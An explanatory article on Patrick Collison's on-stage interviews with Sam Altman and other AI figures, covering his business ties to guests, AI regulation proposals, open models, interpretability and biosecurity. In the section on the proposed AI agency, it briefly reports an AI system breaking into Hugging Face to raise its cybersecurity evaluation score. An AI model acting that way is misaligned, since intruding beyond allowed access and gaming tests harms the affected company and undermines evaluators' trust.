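# Patrick Collison's interviews with Sam Altman and other AI leaders

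## The interviews and Collison's ties to his guests

Patrick Collison is an Irish entrepreneur and the chief executive of Stripe, the payments company he founded in 2010 with his younger brother John, who is its president. Patrick also cofounded the Arc Institute, a biomedical research nonprofit, and sits on the board of Meta. Since 2023 he has interviewed several leading figures of the AI industry on stage, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whom he interviewed twice, three years apart.

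Collison does business with AI labs, the organisations that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but he doesn't run one. He knew Altman for years before OpenAI existed, and he can see from Stripe's payment data how fast the companies building on AI are growing. His position makes his questions worth studying but also harder to interpret, because the people he questions are often his customers, partners or backers.

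### The record

Collison interviewed Altman first, on 9 May 2023, at the Sohn Investment Conference, a charity event for professional investors. The Sohn Conference Foundation's *Sohn 2023* (2023) is a video of the session. Graham Duncan, the foundation's chair, introduced the two men and said he hoped they would get into "the investment implications of AI", according to AssemblyAI's machine transcript.

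The other interviews took place at Stripe Sessions, Stripe's annual customer conference in San Francisco. Attendees run or work for businesses that take payments online, and they mostly want to know what to do about AI in their own companies. Collison interviewed Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, there in April 2024. He interviewed Altman again on 29 April 2026, with Altman as a late substitute. Stripe's programme, *Meet our speakers*, had listed an hour with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president. Collison's only explanation to the audience, according to the transcript in Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, was that "AI is a dynamic space, and there's a lot happening". Some of the questions may therefore have been written for Brockman.

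The next afternoon both Collison brothers interviewed Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Friedman was the architect of GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant for programmers. Gross founded the search startup Greplin and later started an AI team at Apple. The two later ran an investment firm together. Both worked at Meta by the time of the interview, and the programme described each as "Investor and Entrepreneur".

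The table also includes John's on-stage interviews at Sessions with Altman and with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, because people regularly confuse the brothers.

| Date | Event | Guest | Interviewer | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2023 | Sohn Investment Conference | Sam Altman | Patrick | Professional investors |
| 2023 | Stripe Sessions | Sam Altman | John | Stripe customers |
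| 24 April 2024 | Stripe Sessions | Jensen Huang | Patrick | Stripe customers |
| 2025 | Stripe Sessions | Mark Zuckerberg | John | Stripe customers |
| 29 April 2026 | Stripe Sessions | Sam Altman | Patrick | Stripe customers |
| 30 April 2026 | Stripe Sessions | Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross | Patrick and John | Stripe customers |

### Patrick or John

Most of the confusion dates from 2023, when Altman spoke with Patrick Collison at Sohn and with John Collison at Sessions. Stripe's Sessions 2023 page lists the second talk as "Sam Altman in conversation with John Collison". Patrick hosted the main keynote at the same conference, which probably added to the confusion. John was also the interviewer in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*.

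John also hosts Cheeky Pint, a show in which he talks to executives over a beer. Brockman was the first guest, in *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the scaling hypothesis*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI lab Anthropic, followed a few episodes later in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. That episode includes about five minutes on AI progress and safety regulation, in which John, not Patrick, asks the questions.

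In October 2026 John interviewed Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, for an episode that *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) introduced with an invitation to "join John for a pint". But *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison at Silicon Valley & The World* (2026), a profile on the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, still mistakenly credits Patrick with a conversation with the same two guests about the same model. No recording of Patrick interviewing Amodei or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has turned up.

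The joint session of 30 April 2026 has a similar problem, because the speaker labels in *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross in conversation with John and Patrick Collison* (2026) are unreliable. Someone tells Patrick that "we do have to get to the interview at some point", a line the transcript attributes to Gross, who had not yet come on stage. A long question about automating legal and finance work starts under Patrick's name and finishes under John's, and soon afterwards one of the guests jokes about what John really wants from AI. Questions labelled as Patrick's may therefore well be John's.

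### Jensen Huang, April 2024

Huang's company, Nvidia, designs the chips on which most AI labs train and run their models, so he supplies the labs rather than running one. Collison mostly asked him how to run a company. In the passage reproduced in *Patrick Collison and Jensen Huang discussing craft and tenure*, Collison began by noting that Nvidia was worth roughly $2 trillion, close behind Apple and Microsoft, but had 28,000 employees, less than a fifth as many as either. Backstage, he had written down Huang's remark that "craft can only be achieved with tenure", and he asked Huang to say more about it. He added that people at Stripe must think he is "always going on about this craft and beauty stuff" when customers ask only for features, and asked why Huang thought it mattered. Huang answered that customers recognise beauty even when they have no words for it, and that people who have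 worked together for years have knowledge that can't be written into a product specification. *Nvidia's CEO would rather 'torture employees to greatness' than fire them* (Berger, 2024), an article in Fortune, focused on the harsher remark quoted in its title and on Huang's account of working from waking until bedtime. When Collison mentioned the interview two years later, he recalled Huang's 60 direct reports.

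AI itself took up a smaller share of the interview. A blogger's summary, *Patrick Collison's latest interview on Jensen Huang*, gives seven takeaways, and only the last two are about what AI is or does. In one, Huang calls AI a fourth industrial revolution, which turns electricity and data into tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. In the other, asked about Llama 3, then Meta's new open model, he preferred to talk about Llama 2, which he credited with getting whole industries and research fields started on language models. (Anyone can download and run an open model's trained parameters; the speakers in these interviews say "open source".) None of the three accounts includes a question about risk, safety or regulation. They are selective and could have left out a passing question, but a long exchange about the dangers of AI with the head of a chip company would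 probably have appeared in at least one of them.

### Money, boards and charity

Collison had ties to most of these guests, and his ties to Altman are the oldest. In 2026 he estimated that he had known Altman for 18 or 19 years. Altman invested in Stripe at about the time the brothers founded it. Duncan told the Sohn audience that Altman and Paul Graham, cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote the first two cheques. Collison was vaguer in 2026, saying that Altman was perhaps the second or third investor, that he and Graham invested at the same time in Graham's kitchen, and that nobody remembers whose cheque came first. Neither man mentioned whether Altman still owns shares.

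Brockman, whom Collison had planned to interview in 2026, was Stripe's first engineer. He worked there from 2010 to 2015, the year he cofounded OpenAI.

OpenAI is also a large Stripe customer. Altman told the 2026 audience that Stripe's help had been "extremely critical" when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and he described the arrangement as "we scaled, we pay you more money". Stripe's income rises with OpenAI's sales, so Collison has a direct commercial interest in OpenAI doing well. The companies are also partners on Tempo, a blockchain that Stripe developed with the investment firm Paradigm. The project began in the summer of 2025.

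The Arc Institute is another of Collison's ties to his guests. In 2023 Duncan described it as a funder that gives scientists several years of money without conditions. He said Collison had helped him organise the previous year's Sohn conference, which gave everything it raised to Arc, so the 2023 interview also took place among friends of the institute. By April 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of OpenAI, had made Arc a grant. Collison told the audience about it and suggested that he and Altman might get to the details in a moment, but they never did, and neither gave the amount. Altman called Arc "clearly the best sort of AI and bio effort" and predicted that the foundation would become the biggest in the world. Having already received one grant from it, Arc has some reason to hope for another.

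Right after that exchange, Collison told the audience, "This is your interstitial ad for the Arc Institute," using the podcast term for a break to promote a sponsor. He said Arc's goal is the first cure for a complex disease, meaning one caused by a mix of genes and environment, like most cancers and autoimmune diseases. Medicine has cured many infections but, according to Collison, no complex disease. Arc is starting with Alzheimer's and hopes that gene editing and AI together will be enough. It also needed a chief technology officer, and Collison asked the audience to send candidates to a stand downstairs. He said the last person to do that job was Brockman, who spent a sabbatical at Arc and helped train Evo 2, a large AI model for biology. (Collison, unsure of the year, said 2025, but Brockman's leave from OpenAI was in the second half of 2024.) Altman said it was much better to label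 the advertisement than to slip it in. He was right, and Collison was mostly open that evening about his ties to Altman, mentioning the investment, the partnership and the grant himself.

His seat on Meta's board did not come up. Meta (2025) announced on 11 April 2025 that Collison would join as a director on 15 April, and Axios' *Meta adds Dina Powell McCormick, Patrick Collison to board* (2025) adds that he had earlier belonged to the company's Advisory Group. He was not yet on the board when he interviewed Altman in 2023 or Huang in 2024. In 2026 he was a Meta director when he interviewed the head of a competing AI developer and, a day later, two Meta employees. Gross told the audience that he was responsible for Meta's compute strategy (its plans for the computing power that trains and runs its models). His startup Greplin had also been one of Stripe's first customers.

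In August 2026, after all four interviews, Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different AI models. Stripe already handled payments for AI companies, and this further tie to the industry bears on what Collison has said since the interviews. Stripe did not disclose a price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had raised money only months earlier at a reported valuation of $1.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026).

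### What counts as evidence of his views

Because Collison has so many connections to his guests, he may have several reasons for asking a question. His questions show what he thought was worth asking in front of that audience, but not necessarily what he believes. For example, when he asked Altman in 2026 whether open models have a future, he could have been convinced that they do or doubtful.

A premise stated inside a question shows more about Collison's views, because he has to find it at least presentable to build on it. In the same interview, he asked how anyone can run a ten-year investment fund with "a couple of years potentially to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). The question makes sense only if investors should take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within a couple of years. Asking it does not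 commit Collison to expecting AGI that soon, and he hedged as he asked, with "who knows what?"

Collison reveals most when he gives his own answers. He sometimes does so while interviewing, as when he told Huang that "we believe that the craft and beauty really matters" and conceded that customers never request it. He does so more often when someone else is conducting the interview.

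## Altman at the Sohn conference, May 2023

Collison interviewed Altman eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. He opened by joking that his guest the year before, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX had since collapsed, was "clearly the wrong Sam". He then asked Altman several dozen short questions, on subjects from nuclear secrets to interest rates, and rarely asked more than one or two follow-ups on each.

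The fullest written record is AssemblyAI's machine transcript, which has no speaker labels and many errors. For example, where Collison asks whether progress might "asymptote", or level off, the transcript has "ask them toad". Readers have to infer who is speaking from context, which is usually clear enough.

### Whether progress would level off

Collison's first serious question was what people would blame if the models stopped improving. Altman didn't expect that to happen. If it did, he thought the cause would be some hidden limit in current designs that kept models from noticing their own mistakes and therefore from discovering much that was new. Collison suggested the limit might be more mundane, since labs were already training on roughly all the text on the internet and could not find a hundred times more. Altman agreed that the "naive plan" of scaling up on internet text would stop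 working and said labs would need new techniques. But he thought a shortage of data should not stop them, as long as models became smart enough to write good training data.

Progress did not level off. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that by September 2026 the company's agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days.

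Collison also asked whether GPT-4 would be smarter if Altman personally did all of its reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare several of a model's answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers get higher scores from the second. Altman said that in some fields the people giving feedback now had to be experts, and that smart graduate students would become very important. He didn't know whether OpenAI needed one of them or 10,000.

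### An atomic energy agency for AI

Collison then asked, "Should nuclear secrets be classified?" Altman said probably yes, but he thought secrecy was only part of the reason the world had avoided nuclear disaster. He also credited luck and the huge amount of energy a weapons programme needed, which for a long time meant that only states could run one. Another factor he cited was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. This is a reasonable answer about nuclear history, but Collison was presumably also asking whether AI labs should keep their methods secret. Altman didn't mention that OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or how it had trained it.

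Asked for the biggest lesson of nuclear non-proliferation, Altman warned against learning too much from any earlier technology. But he said nuclear materials and AI supercomputers "do have some similarities", and proposed "something like an IAEA for AI", a global regulator that every country would join, to oversee extremely powerful training systems. He added that he knew how naive this sounded.

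Collison then asked what the agency should do first if it existed tomorrow. Altman said it should set a threshold. Any developer whose system exceeded it would have to submit to audits, give the agency "full visibility" and pass safety tests before release. He said a threshold based on compute would be the easiest to apply, and one based on capabilities would be the best, though capabilities are harder to measure. Compute is simple to count because a developer knows before training starts how many chips it will use and for how long. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. A capability threshold addresses the danger directly, but it requires tests that someone has to design and that can't be run until at least part of the training is done.

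This was the most concrete answer Altman gave on safety that day. He did not say who would write the tests or what would happen to a lab that failed them. Tests before release would also miss accidents inside a lab. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes one such case, in which an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face to raise its score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused its model training afterwards.

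Next Collison raised an objection, which he attributed to "the more pugilistic side", that China won't go along, so the West would only be handicapping itself. Altman replied that many people who are sure what China will do have never been there or talked to anyone who has negotiated with it. He said an agreement would be "super hard", but nobody wants to destroy the world and it was worth trying. His reply mostly criticized the people who make the objection. He gave no reason particular to China for it to join, and he offered no plan in case it refused.

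The rest of Altman's reply was better. He said that large training runs use enough energy to be noticed, and that very few companies make the most capable chips. Governments could require those companies to build in a monitor that reports when a chip is connected to more than 10,000 others. This would at least make cheating easier to detect, as long as China had to buy its best chips from companies that other governments could regulate. Collison moved on without questioning the idea. Later he asked why Chinese AI papers had so little influence despite their number. Altman said that many people suspected China of holding back its best work, but that he was just "confused".

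Altman (2023) put the proposal in writing a week after the interview, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which suggested licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, followed on 22 May. It describes an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Models below the threshold, including open ones, would need no licence or audit. Collison had therefore got Altman to state the main points of OpenAI's policy about two weeks before the company published it.

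Three and a half years later there is still no such agency. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes what governments have set up instead. The United Nations has a forum for all 193 member states and a scientific panel that declines to recommend policies. China has persuaded 29 countries to sign up to a World AI Cooperation Organization. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree a framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His suggested starting points were much the same as Altman's list in 2023: safety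 measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

In July 2026 Altman proposed a revised version of the idea, a US-led forum that would share AI with the countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Sharing AI gives other countries a reason to join, which his answer to Collison lacked, although American leadership could make the forum harder for China to accept. SiliconANGLE also points out that inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, whereas outsiders see very little of what a lab trains inside a data centre.

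### Open models

Collison said one of his big surprises that year had been the progress of open models, which had moved at a "frenzy pace" over the previous 60 days. He asked how good they would be in a year. Altman instead estimated how far they would lag, saying "a couple of years behind, maybe". He thought the gap was good because it would give people more time to work out how to handle "some of the scarier things".

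That forecast was wrong. By late 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones, and Lehane expected open models to "increasingly approach today's frontier". The error matters because Altman was counting on the gap to give extra time for safety. By July 2026 he was looking for another way to get that time. Axios reports that he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

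Collison also relayed an argument from David Luan, a former OpenAI executive who had started his own AI company. Luan argued that economically useful work is only a small part of what a mind could do, so fairly good open models might be enough for most of that work. Altman agreed for many valuable tasks, but said that curing cancer, discovering new physics and inventing superintelligence were economically valuable too, and would need the biggest models. Collison, who joined Facebook's board two years later, asked whether the company should release Llama, a language model it had so far offered only to researchers. Altman said it "probably should". He called the company's AI strategy "confused at best" but expected Facebook to become a serious competitor.

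### What would lower p(doom)

"P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition or time limit, so two people's figures are often hard to compare. Collison avoided that problem by asking Altman what discovery would raise or lower his figure, though this meant Altman never had to state the figure.

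Altman first answered that most of the work between 2023 and superintelligence would move it one way or the other. This was true but too general to be useful, and Collison asked whether he was watching anything in particular. Altman said he didn't think human feedback was "the right long term solution" for making AI safe. It made models easier to use, he said, but "I don't think we can rely on that." People who rate answers can see what a model wrote but not why, and a model trained to produce answers they rate highly may behave differently in a situation they never rated. Late in the interview, Collison asked whether GPT-4 was too closely fitted to its training problems. Altman said OpenAI did not understand the human-feedback stage well and might be doing something like "brain damage" to the model. In his Senate testimony a week later, he called human feedback OpenAI's primary method of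 shaping GPT-4's behaviour after its initial training.

Altman wanted mechanistic interpretability instead. Researchers try to work out which parts of a neural network, often called circuits, produce a given behaviour, then alter those parts to check that the behaviour changes as they predicted. Altman thought that if this could be made reliable, along with "a whole bunch of things beyond that", "everybody's P doom would go down a lot". Collison had also asked what would push it up, but Altman named nothing.

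Altman said that not enough of this work was being done. Collison asked why not, given how many people say they are worried. Altman replied that most of those people "spend their days on Twitter saying they're really worried about AI safety", and that the field needed technical work rather than "long philosophical diatribes". This is the weakest answer in the interview, because Altman had far more say than people on Twitter over how many researchers and chips OpenAI gave to interpretability. On that, he said only that OpenAI was "shifting a lot more effort" to safety work.

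That July OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team formed to find ways of controlling AI smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received that compute. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the work supported his account. By 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on monitoring its models than on studying their internal workings. Lehane says monitoring is the most urgent subject for industry standards, and that OpenAI now monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning.

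Collison said many in the audience were active philanthropists and asked what they should do next if they wanted to fund interpretability. Altman recommended grants to individuals or small groups with technical ideas, including graduate students and even undergraduates. He said they would also need access to powerful models, and that OpenAI was working on ways to support independent researchers. Collison asked whether the field was short of skills as well as money. Altman thought six months was enough to turn a smart physicist into a productive AI researcher, and said OpenAI had a programme that did this astonishingly well. A donor could have acted on this advice immediately, though Altman named no organisation to fund and left the labs in control of access to the models.

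### AI companions

Collison suspected that people were underestimating AI companions, especially once users could talk to them aloud. Altman agreed, and said an acquaintance was "pretty sure" their children would have more AI friends than human ones. Altman wanted a social norm that people always know whether they are talking to a machine. Collison pointed out that knowing might not help much. Users of Replika, an early companion app, presumably knew it was software, yet they were discussing online how to cope with the "trauma" of upgrades that changed a friend's personality. Altman had no remedy. Lawmakers have since concentrated on children, and in September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a California bill that would require age checks and independent audits for companion chatbots, according to Lehane.

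### Interest rates, growth and cancer research

Noting that the conference was a financial event, Collison asked how AI would change real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. Altman said he tried not to make such predictions but thought rates would "change a lot". He didn't say in which direction. He did expect a massive increase in economic growth, and presumed that statisticians would be able to measure it.

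Collison suggested that the early years of this growth would need enormous amounts of capital. Once AI had worked out the right cancer treatments and reactor designs, somebody would have to pay to build the factories and reactors. "I would take the other side of that," Altman said. He thought people allocate capital so badly that knowing exactly what to do would save more than the building would cost. He asked Collison how much the world spends on cancer research. Collison estimated $8 billion or $9 billion a year from the US National Institutes of Health, plus some small multiple of that from drug companies. Altman guessed $50 billion to $100 billion in total. If an AI could identify the one right project, he said, then even at $500 million a year (1% or less of his estimate of current spending) it would be a great gain in efficiency.

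Altman was talking about the cost of one cure and Collison about the total, so they disagreed less than it seemed. If each cure became a hundred times cheaper, investors might well pay for so many more that total spending rose. Altman's example also leaves out the costs that remain once the answer is known, such as clinical trials and manufacturing. The exchange bears on the interest-rate question too, since heavy demand for capital tends to push rates up, but neither man made the connection. So far AI has absorbed a great deal of capital, mostly for data centres and chips, and nobody has yet used it to identify the one right cancer project. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation made an initial commitment of $25 billion, part of it for curing diseases. OpenAI said the health money would start with things like shared datasets and funding for scientists.

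Later in the interview, Altman made the case for large amounts of capital. He listed the four companies he was most involved in: OpenAI, the fusion company Helion, the longevity company Retro and the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin. Each had raised at least $100 million before it had a product. He thought Silicon Valley had forgotten how to make bets like these. Collison said Elon Musk had started the two most successful hardware companies of the past 20 years, and asked why there weren't more people like him. Altman had no idea and asked what Collison thought. Collison blamed the culture of both founders and investors. He said there were only a handful of ways to fund a company, each with its own incentives, and that people would probably invent more.

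Altman suggested paying 100 very talented people $250,000 a year for ten years, at a total cost of $250 million, letting them do what they like, and taking the right to invest in any company they start. Collison said this was more or less how universities work, and that Arc was trying to do something similar more deliberately. He also asked which company not known for AI would gain the most from it. Altman first said an investment fund that used AI to beat everyone else, then Microsoft.

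### Synthetic biology

Near the end Collison asked how, "if at all", governments should regulate synthetic biology, given everything Altman had learned from thinking about AI safety. Altman said he would like "to not have another synthetic pathogen cause a global pandemic". The word "another" implies that people made the virus behind Covid-19, which scientists dispute. A few minutes later Collison said, more cautiously, "if it is true that COVID was engineered".

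Collison asked what anyone could do about the risk of someone making a pathogen. He said that the work doesn't take much equipment and is hard to see from outside, so some of the difficulties are the same as with AI. Altman thought biology was much harder, because a lab making a virus needs neither vast amounts of energy nor thousands of chips. He admitted that he hadn't thought about it as much. If someone told him this was a problem and asked what to do, he said, "I would call you." He then asked Collison, "So what should we do?"

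Collison said he had no ready prescription, then talked for longer than he had at any other point. He started with monitoring, such as sequencing the genetic material in wastewater to see which pathogens are spreading. He wasn't sure how much this would help against an attack but wanted it anyway. He found it "crazy" that nobody has a large dataset linking the infections people catch to their health years later.

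Collison then divided engineered pathogens into slight modifications of existing ones and entirely new ones. He thought much more progress was possible against the modified ones. People are most susceptible to a limited number of disease families, so scientists could develop vaccines and treatments that work against every variant in a family. Entirely new pathogens worried him more, because the possible designs are endless. But a virus can enter a human cell in only so many ways, and he suggested that researchers might prepare treatments against each of them. He also wanted far more spare capacity for making vaccines, and hoped that mRNA technology, which lets one factory switch between vaccines, would make that easier.

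He said there was no "silver bullet" and that a country could plausibly do everything on his list and still fall short. When Altman added that the world should get much better at rapid treatment and vaccination, Collison brought up clinical trials. Scientists had a candidate Covid vaccine in January 2020, and much of the delay after that came from testing whether it worked and was safe. He thought faster trials were among the "lowest hanging fruit" in all of biomedicine. Altman agreed completely, and Collison noted that he had invested in TrialSpark, a company that runs trials.

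Altman's answer is knowledgeable, but it doesn't address Collison's question, which was about regulation. The measures he listed would help people detect or survive an outbreak, but wouldn't stop anyone from making a pathogen. Neither man mentioned the obvious control, which is making companies that sell custom DNA screen each order for dangerous sequences. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a California bill that would require this, and Lehane describes the bill as a safeguard against biological threats that AI makes possible. Collison and Altman had discussed AI and engineered pathogens as separate dangers that a regulator might handle in similar ways, but they didn't discuss whether AI might help someone make a pathogen.

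### Permits and abundance

Collison's last long question was about a book that the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson were then writing, which appeared in 2025 as *Abundance*. He summarised their argument that a fair, prosperous and green society needs much more of almost everything, and that well-meant restrictions, above all permits, hold it back. He asked Altman how far that matched his experience.

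Altman said the problem was huge but that he distrusted people who call it the only one. Helion found the approval process for fusion power so painful that it was considering odd alternatives to waiting for a connection to the American grid, such as desalinating water in a country with its own nuclear authority. When Collison asked for the single biggest obstacle, Altman chose a lack of belief that people can make the future better. He said regulation makes this worse, because each additional "gate" makes a fragile project much less likely to happen and people eventually try less.

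Earlier in the same conversation, Altman had called for a worldwide agency that would have to approve the most powerful AI systems. The two views are compatible if the agency covers only a few very large developers, as his proposed threshold was meant to ensure. But a founder who has watched permits slow down fusion has good reason to wonder whether a new regulator would stay that narrow. Collison had asked about both subjects within the hour and was in a good position to raise this. Instead he asked why the technology industry no longer had any leading founders in their twenties, and Altman said that something had "really gone wrong".

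## Altman, Friedman and Gross at Stripe Sessions, April 2026

In 2023, Collison's first serious question to Altman was what people would blame if AI stopped improving. In 2026, he opened by saying that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the Singularity began on 1 January, which made the day of the interview day 119. The Singularity is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement so much that the future becomes hard to predict. Altman replied that it did feel "like we are somehow in the takeoff" and that he wouldn't dispute the date.

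Collison was half joking, but it is a large claim for the head of an AI lab to accept. He asked Altman whether OpenAI had seen the same jump as Stripe, whose growth curves had turned sharply upward around the new year, but didn't ask for evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Altman said OpenAI had seen the jump, and thought the models had crossed some threshold, especially in coding. That shows AI had become much more useful, which could happen without any self-improvement. Later, advising Stripe, Altman said "don't assume that the entire socioeconomic system completely reconfigures" and called the world "a little bit delusional" about this. Collison didn't ask how he reconciled this view with the takeoff, though it is hard to believe both.

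Collison asked why coding models had suddenly started to work, and whether there had been "a research trick". Altman credited better reasoning, more data and feedback from programmers who used the models. He added that people pursue something harder once they know it is possible, which may be why several companies succeeded at about the same time. But he couldn't say why one model works well enough when the one before it doesn't. He said he still couldn't explain why GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was the one that impressed people.

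### Whether OpenAI will compete with its customers

Collison asked Altman about the fear that AI labs will move from selling models to selling finished products, "gobbling up the value chain voraciously", until they become a "hegemonic force". Altman answered, "I think some of them do want that. We don't." He wanted OpenAI to be a utility that sells metered intelligence for other companies to build on, much as Stripe earns more when its customers do. He said he would accept low margins forever if the company could be huge and grow fast, though he admitted he didn't yet know exactly how to do this.

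He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on OpenAI's good intentions: as AI gets smarter, customers can tell an agent to move their work to a competitor, so no lab can charge much more than the others. This is plausible, but it only concerns prices. A company that earns little on each unit of intelligence has, if anything, more reason to sell finished products as well. Low margins don't rule out dominance either. Many electricity companies have no local competitor, yet their margins are modest because regulators limit what they charge.

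Altman's other answers that evening don't fit the utility model well. He had already said that OpenAI wanted Codex, its coding agent, to cover "all the work you do in front of a computer", and that it was about 10% of the way there outside coding. When Collison asked how durable AI startups are, Altman said that any company patching a weakness in today's models would probably lose its business to the next model. Ten weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Many software companies already sell products that do this. Collison responded to the utility answer only by offering "tips and tricks" for running a low-margin business.

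### Bubbles and ten-year bets

Collison said he didn't think there was a bubble in capital spending on data centres and chips, because the figures he saw looked reasonable next to the demand, though he said he was no expert. He then asked, "If we were in a CapEx bubble in the future, how would we tell?"

This was a good way to put it, because it called for a test instead of a forecast, but Altman had no test to offer. He said that as an investor he had gone back to people who had predicted a crash exactly right, and found that they had also predicted one ten other times in the previous ten years. Collison added the old joke about economists having predicted eight of the last three recessions. Neither man suggested anything to measure, such as whether AI revenue pays for the chips before they become obsolete, or how much of the construction depends on debt. Altman did say that revenue was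 rising to meet the cost, and that demand for cheap enough intelligence is "effectively uncapped".

OpenAI had already committed to $600 billion of data-centre capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic opportunity* (2026). Gross said the next day that spending on AI computing was just under 1% of the world's GDP, and that he expected it to exceed 2% of America's. Meta is one of the big spenders, so Collison, as a Meta director, also had some stake in the answer.

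Collison learned more by asking how anyone can run a ten-year fund when AGI may be a couple of years away. Altman said that planning ten years ahead now takes "a real suspension of disbelief", but that people have to live as if things will carry on in an understandable way. Collison asked how far ahead OpenAI plans. "We sign 20-year power and land agreements," Altman said. Collison then asked about the product, and Altman said he could see it clearly for two years and much less clearly after that. His replies to these two follow-ups answered the bubble question better than his direct answer had. OpenAI is taking on 20-year obligations to supply products it can foresee for only two years, and it will still owe the money if demand falls short.

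### AI in science

Altman hoped that faster science would be AI's greatest contribution to human life. He said that excellent scientists were reporting better ideas with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model, and that models were making "small but important discoveries". He wanted a decade's worth of science in a year. Asked which field people were overlooking, he chose materials science, and Collison suggested new catalysts as an example.

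When Collison asked for dates, Altman guessed that a fusion reactor would turn a profit within five years and that hypersonic passenger flights were probably more than ten years away. Collison didn't return to his 2023 point about the cost of building what AI designs, although that cost would be a much bigger problem if a decade of discoveries arrived in a year.

### Iterative deployment

Collison ended by saying that some version of AI seemed "kind of inevitable" and asking how Altman hoped his own involvement would change the outcome. Altman had started from the same premise in May 2015, when he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

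Altman's answer was iterative deployment, releasing models in stages as they improve so that society can adapt and the developer can learn from how people use them. He called it the most controversial decision in OpenAI's history. When the company released ChatGPT, he said, others thought only a small set of people concerned with AI safety should have the technology, keep it "locked up" and share what it produced. He described this as the "rough consensus plan" before OpenAI, and thought it would have concentrated power dangerously.

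Some people did hold views like this. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous", in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI that escapes human control, went further when Altman sent him a draft essay on OpenAI's plans. His *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* compares giving everyone early access to AGI to "a nuclear bomb in every household" and favours doing the research in private. Altman's description omits that Soares also rejects control of the world by a small group, and wants everyone to share the benefits and to have access once the most dangerous period is over.

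The bigger problem with Altman's account is that OpenAI's founders had planned something similar. In June 2015 he proposed that a foundation should own the technology, and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use it in unclear cases. That November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. Sutskever answered Hassabis's objection by telling Musk that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI has published this exchange in its defence against Musk. Altman was also writing in 2015 about "individual empowerment" and spreading AI widely, so his commitment to access dates back at least that far, but he combined it with a plan for a small group to decide the hard cases.

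These emails are mostly about publishing research and code, whereas ChatGPT let people use a model that OpenAI had not published. A better test of the supposed consensus is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Many academic researchers called the danger overblown, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

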